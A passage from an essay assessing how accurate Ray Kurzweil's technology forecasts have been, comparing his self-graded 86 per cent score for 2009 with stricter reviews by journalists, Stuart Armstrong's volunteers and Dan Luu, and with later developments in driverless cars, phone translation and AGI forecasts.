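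Kurzweil is less strict about the economy. He predicted "continuous economic expansion and prosperity" in the ten years to 2009, "despite occasional corrections". Rennie described the forecast as running through 2019, but the item that Kurzweil grades ends in 2009. Kurzweil's figures show that American output, adjusted for inflation, grew by about 20 per cent between 1999 and 2009, and he says that it fell only in 2009. But when his figures are divided by population, output per person fell in both 2008 and 2009, by 3.8 per cent in all. Because his prediction allowed for corrections, he can count even a severe recession as part of a continuous expansion.

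Kurzweil marks his stock market prediction only partially correct, but that too is generous. The Dow Jones index began 1999 a little under 10,000 and ended 2009 a little over it. He says shares nevertheless did better than bonds, which had "significant losses", but American bonds returned considerably more than American shares over the period.

The cancer prediction was modest, and deaths did fall. Deaths from heart disease, also covered by the prediction, fell further, from 259.9 per 100,000 Americans in 1999 to 211.0 in 2006. But Kurzweil also predicted that bioengineered treatments would cause the decline, and the evidence for that is thin. He says only some of the new heart drugs are "early examples of bioengineering". For cancer, he says the effects of the new gene-based drugs will appear in statistics after 2007, the last year he cites. The lower cancer death rate is therefore not evidence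 that those drugs had worked.

### Selection bias

Kurzweil generally replies to his critics that they pick out his few failures and ignore the rest. He says that one commentator listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and left out almost all of the 127 that were correct or essentially correct. In the January letter, which Rennie quotes in IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil asked for reviews without selection bias or "myopic interpretations of both the words used and the current reality".

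Kurzweil is right that three hits and five misses among selected predictions don't show that five-eighths of the whole list failed. Even if Anissimov was right about all seven of his examples, the other 101 of the 108 predictions, or 93.5 per cent, could have been correct. Rennie's examples are also harder than average. Kurzweil marks only five of the thirteen in the table correct, or 38 per cent, compared with 78 per cent of the full list.

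But Rennie's examples can support a different conclusion, that Kurzweil grades leniently. This requires only some predictions that Kurzweil marked correct but his own evidence doesn't support, and the entries on video calls, keyboards and bioengineered cancer treatments are reasonable candidates. We can't tell from these examples how often this happens. The strict score would drop from 78.2 to 62.6 per cent if one in five of the 115 "correct" grades were too high, but only to about 75 per cent if just five grades were. Someone other than Kurzweil would have to grade the whole list or a random sample to find out which is closer.

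A critic can also avoid the charge of cherry-picking by using examples that Kurzweil himself selected. The blogger at The Bean Stalk took twelve predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil had set apart in the book and judged most of them wrong. That is one reader's opinion of a short list, and the list may not be typical of the other predictions.

Kurzweil also objected directly to Rennie's article, beginning with the word "foolproof". An editor had inserted it after Rennie reviewed the edited text, and the editors of IEEE Spectrum said in their note that they regretted the word.

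## Other reviews of Kurzweil's record

In May 2009, a year and a half before Rennie's article, Daniel Lyons wrote in *I, Robot*, a Newsweek article, that Kurzweil claimed to have a "foolproof, data-driven methodology" for predicting the future. Lyons checked some of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and called many of them "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil sent the magazine a long letter of corrections but did not object to the word "foolproof". He was more concerned about Lyons's assessment of his predictions.

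### Newsweek and Forbes

Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second (20 petaflops), his estimate for the human brain. Lyons pointed out that the fastest machine had only just passed one petaflop. Kurzweil told him that all of Google amounted to a giant supercomputer capable of 20 petaflops. In his letter, he instead cited Sequoia, a 20-petaflop machine that IBM was building for 2012, to show that he was only "off by a few years".

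One petaflop is a twentieth of what Kurzweil predicted, but if the fastest machines double in speed every year, they make up a factor of 20 in about 4.3 years (log₂ 20). The actual delay was close to that. Sequoia started up in 2012 with a theoretical peak of 20 petaflops and reached about 16 on the standard benchmark. The Chinese machine Tianhe-2 passed 20 on that benchmark in June 2013. Kurzweil's second defence was therefore much better than his first, in which he stretched "supercomputer" to cover a whole company's data centres.

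Lyons also asked who hadn't expected the Internet to catch on, and Kurzweil answered "virtually everyone". Gizmodo's *Can Ray Kurzweil's Rosy Predictions Stand Up To Fact-Checking?* objected that many colleges and even some high schools were already online in the late 1980s. It granted, however, that computing had since advanced faster than a lot of people would have predicted.

In March 2012 Alex Knapp of Forbes reviewed twelve of the 2009 predictions and called them mostly inaccurate. Bloggers at The New Atlantis had been planning a similar review. Their favourite of the predictions was that falling prices would spread from computers to the rest of the economy. American consumer prices rose by almost 29 per cent between 1999 and 2009.

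Forbes published Kurzweil's reply in full, and 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) reprints much of it. He called Knapp's analysis "idiosyncratic and biased" and complained again that a critic had reviewed only a few items. Some of his corrections are fair. For instance, Knapp had treated bioengineering as if it meant only gene therapy, but the term is broader. However, Kurzweil's own example was a stem cell therapy that he said could repair heart attack damage. It was still experimental in 2012, so it can't have reduced deaths by 2009. On dictation, he argued that text messages and questions to Apple's assistant Siri count as text too. Those do count, but he had predicted that speech would produce most text.

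Kurzweil also changed how he described his "essentially correct" grade. In 2010 he gave it to twelve predictions that he expected to come true soon. In 2012 he said it meant that a prediction "came true in 2010 or 2011", and he still counted twelve. This implies that all twelve had come true by the end of 2011, including the one about a household with a hundred computers, but he offered no new count to support it.

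Lyons, Knapp and Rennie all compared Kurzweil's predictions with events. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt, attacked the theory behind the predictions in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), an essay for IEEE Spectrum's special report on the singularity. He denied that technological progress was accelerating, and argued that his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, had seen more important changes than he had. As an example of careless extrapolation, he noted that people using brain-machine interfaces could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts therefore expected such devices to match the speed of speech by 2020, ignoring the intense concentration that each bit required. Even if all 147 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had come true, Nordmann could still be right about extrapolation.

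### Armstrong's volunteers

Unlike the journalists' reviews, Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) dealt with Kurzweil's complaint about selection bias. Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, first drew ten of the 2009 predictions at random and judged five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He then recruited other people to grade the whole list, because he didn't trust a single grader.

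He describes the design in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. He divided the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on the web forum LessWrong and on a futurology forum at Reddit. Nine of the eighteen people who volunteered submitted assessments. Each received the numbers from 1 to 172 in a different random order and graded as many statements as they liked in that order, on a five-point scale from true to false. They made 531 assessments in total, almost a third of them by Olivia Schaefer, who graded all 172 statements.

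Armstrong gave Kurzweil until 2011, about as much extra time as Kurzweil gave himself, so the deadline can't explain much of the difference between their results. Armstrong's rules on wording were much stricter than Kurzweil's. Volunteers had to decide what a reader in 1999 would have understood by "routinely" or "most", and to give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt on ambiguous statements. Armstrong also told them that a prediction was something "that allows you to make a profit", meaning that a person who believed it in 1999 could have used it, which is close to Rennie's standard. But he told them not to mark a statement down for being obvious, so the exercise tests only half of Rennie's dilemma.

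Armstrong's volunteers judged 42 per cent of the statements they assessed true or weakly true, and 46 per cent false or weakly false. Kurzweil had rated 86 per cent of his predictions correct or essentially correct. A separate group on Youtopia, a site where people earned points for good works, judged 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false, but its members could choose which statements to grade. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator" who was very poor at assessing himself.

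In 2020 he repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019. Thirty-four people answered a call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, and graded at least some of 105 statements. Twenty-four of them graded every statement.

| Grade | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
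| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

Kurzweil did much worse over twenty years than over ten. The larger panel also lets us measure how much the graders agreed. They graded statements from 1 to 5, and the standard deviation of the grades for a statement averaged 0.97. Complete agreement would give 0, and an even spread across all five grades would give 1.4. The graders were unanimous on only five statements, mostly about virtual reality, and judged all five false. The statement with the best average grade was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

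The gap between 42 and 86 per cent may not be entirely Kurzweil's fault. A reader of Armstrong's results suggested that the volunteers might not have known how far some technologies had spread, and nobody tested this by showing them Kurzweil's evidence. Armstrong also split the text into smaller statements than Kurzweil did. If four statements depend on one another and the first is false, a grader who separates them records four failures where Kurzweil might record one. Still, two groups working from the same text put him below 50 per cent, and not knowing about a few products would hardly explain a score about half of the one he gave himself.

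### Luu's stricter count

In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed a group of well-known futurists and gave Kurzweil a score of 7 per cent. He used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions because Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited it to support the 86 per cent figure. Luu graded the predictions as written, leaving out those too vague to judge. Four of the remaining 59 passed, or seven of 62 if he included some borderline cases.

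Luu scored a different set of predictions. The Wikipedia list mixes forecasts for the early 2000s, 2009, 2010 and 2019, and whoever compiled it probably preferred striking claims to dull ones. Luu also marks a compound prediction wrong if any part of it is false. For example, Kurzweil wrote that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were widely used by then but genetic algorithms were not, so Kurzweil gets no credit for what may have been the most important thing he got right.

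Luu criticized Armstrong's method just as harshly, arguing that the total of all the grades was a poor measure of the share of predictions that were true, since most graders skipped many of them. His concern about precision is fair, because 531 assessments of 172 statements average only about three each. But he seems to have misunderstood how the volunteers for 2009 chose predictions when he said they picked them arbitrarily. They followed separate random lists, with three slips in all, and random lists leave scattered gaps like those he noticed. When Armstrong averaged the results by volunteer instead of by assessment, they hardly changed.

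The choice of average matters more when counting true predictions. A reply on LessWrong, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, recalculated the 2019 results after removing the graders with large gaps. Of the 105 statements, three count as true if the mean grade has to be below 1.5, six if the median has to be 1, and 14 if "true" only has to be the most common grade. Kurzweil's share of true predictions therefore ranges from 3 to 13 per cent. The reply also rejects Luu's suggestion that everything short of "true" is false, arguing that forecasting an unlikely event for 2010 that happens in 2011 is a very different error from forecasting one that never happens.

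### The missing baseline

In January 2011, while readers were still arguing about Kurzweil's self-assessment, Aaron Saenz of the technology site Singularity Hub raised a more basic problem. He argued that predictions like Kurzweil's are too imprecise to score, and that a score means little without a baseline for how well other people would have done.

The second objection applies to Kurzweil's critics as much as to Kurzweil. Suppose 60 of a forecaster's 100 predictions are safe ones that any informed person would think 90 per cent likely, and the other 40 are long shots with a 10 per cent chance. The forecaster can expect to get 54 + 4 = 58 right with no special insight. Another forecaster who makes only long shots and gets 30 right has done something remarkable. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his public bets, and Luu explains that Caplan mostly waited for other people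 to say something rash and bet against it.

Kurzweil's list mixes safe predictions with long shots. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked "intelligent roads are in use" false and the next statement, that local roads were still mostly conventional, true. The second was true only because nothing had changed. Armstrong wrote that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, but when a reader asked what the chance rate was, the reply was that the comparison was a subjective impression.

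It is also hard to judge afterwards how obvious a prediction was when it was made. Two readers of Armstrong's results argued about whether China's economic growth had been obvious in 1999. One said that China already had the seventh-largest economy in the world and was growing faster than the six above it. The other replied that people had been equally sure about Japan in the 1980s, just before it stagnated. Kurzweil had likewise complained to Newsweek that people call his predictions obvious once they have come true.

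Comparisons with other futurists are a partial substitute. Luu's method gives the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, so Kurzweil's 7 per cent is ordinary for the profession. The programmer Steve Yegge got about 50 per cent, but on only nine predictions, most of them for the next five to ten years. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, graded three science fiction writers more gently and found that Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time and Robert Heinlein about 35 per cent of the time. Many of their predictions looked more than 50 years ahead. He placed Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu thinks this is too kind, because Karnofsky counted "weakly true" grades in Kurzweil's favour and relied on Armstrong's totals of all the grades.

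A better test has to begin before the outcome is known. Another of Armstrong's readers proposed that Kurzweil publish new predictions and that non-experts immediately say which they agree with, so that the two could be compared ten years later. A second reader remembered doing something similar as a teenager, marking where he or she agreed or disagreed in the margins of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and promised to look for the book. Such a comparison would still understate the work of coming up with the predictions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks provides a model for addressing imprecision. In 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel with dates attached, and he has reviewed them publicly every year since.

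### Driverless cars in 2026

Rennie's two examples of predictions that could mislead a business were about driverless cars and speech translation. Both technologies have made a lot of progress since he wrote.

Kurzweil has given several dates for self-driving cars. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* he expected that "cybernetic chauffeurs" would arrive in the early 2000s and communicate with other vehicles and roadside sensors. In 1999 he expected intelligent roads by 2009, and thought that by 2019 computers would do most of the driving and people would no longer be allowed to drive unassisted on highways.

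Kurzweil was right about driverless cars, and anyone who called them a fantasy in 2010 was wrong. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now gives hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Kurzweil described cars that relied on help from the road, but these cars find their way with their own sensors and maps. He also expected automation to reach long-distance highways first, while local roads stayed conventional. Instead, Waymo began on city streets and opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, in the San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles areas.

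Kurzweil's dates were worse, since Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, eleven years after his date for intelligent roads. Computers are still far from doing most of the driving. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars have covered only a tiny fraction of that in all their years of service. A company that had prepared for 2009 would have needed funding for more than a decade before it had a customer, which is the kind of problem Rennie had in mind when he wrote about investors and dates in IEEE Spectrum.

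### Speech translation in 2026

Kurzweil was closer on translation, at least in describing the product. He predicted translating telephones for the early 2000s in his first book and for 2009 in his second. In 2012 he told Forbes that apps combining speech recognition and translation worked "quite well" and were popular. Luu strongly disagreed, calling the technology basically hopeless in 2010 and good for little more than helping a tourist get around even in 2022.

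Phone translation has improved a great deal since then. In January 2024 Samsung began selling phones that translate both sides of an ordinary call, at first in 13 languages, and Apple added live call translation to the iPhone in September 2025. This is almost exactly what Kurzweil described, a telephone that routinely translates between many pairs of languages. The literal reading of his prediction no longer looks far-fetched, although having the function on a phone doesn't mean people commonly use it. These phones arrived about fifteen years after the date in the 1999 book.

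Both cases fit a pattern described in *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post based on its author's reading of many old forecasts. According to the post, futurists have generally judged what would be feasible much better than educated opinion did, but have often expected it too soon. Knowing what will become feasible may be enough for a government deciding whether to fund research or a student choosing a subject, but it is much less useful to a company that has to pay its staff until the technology arrives.

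The delays also vary too much for a reader to correct the predictions with a simple rule. The supercomputer was about four years late, the driverless taxi eleven and the translating telephone fifteen, while the chess computer that Kurzweil expected by 1998 won in 1997. A reader who added ten years to every predicted date would have been badly wrong about two of the four.

### Kurzweil's reputation since 2023

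The rise of chatbots has done more for Kurzweil's reputation than any argument about his predictions for 2009. He has said since 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and for most of that time this sounded eccentric. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that people in five-minute text conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. This doesn't settle Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, which requires much longer interviews, but few people would now call his side of it foolish. AI researchers also expect faster progress than they did. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, 2,778 of them gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before.

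*Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (Marcus, 2024) reports that Kurzweil has kept to his forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029. Gary Marcus had understood him to be moving the date to perhaps 2032, but Kurzweil wrote to say that he had neither revised nor redefined his forecast. He still expected AI "that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can" by 2029, though matching the best human poets might take longer. Marcus, a prominent critic of such forecasts, congratulated him for sticking to his position. Because this forecast has a date and a definition, it is much easier to check than most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009.

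Kurzweil's admirers treat his score as settled. In 2026 Diamandis published *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* in Metatrends, with "86% Accuracy" in its full title. It advertises an afternoon with Kurzweil at MIT, where the topics include what the world will look like "when AGI arrives in 2029". The percentage comes from Kurzweil's own grading of 147 predictions for 2009, all from one book, though Diamandis has described them as the predictions Kurzweil has made "since the 1990's". Being right about AGI in 2029 would be a far greater achievement than a good score for 2009, but it wouldn't change how many of those 147 predictions came true on time.
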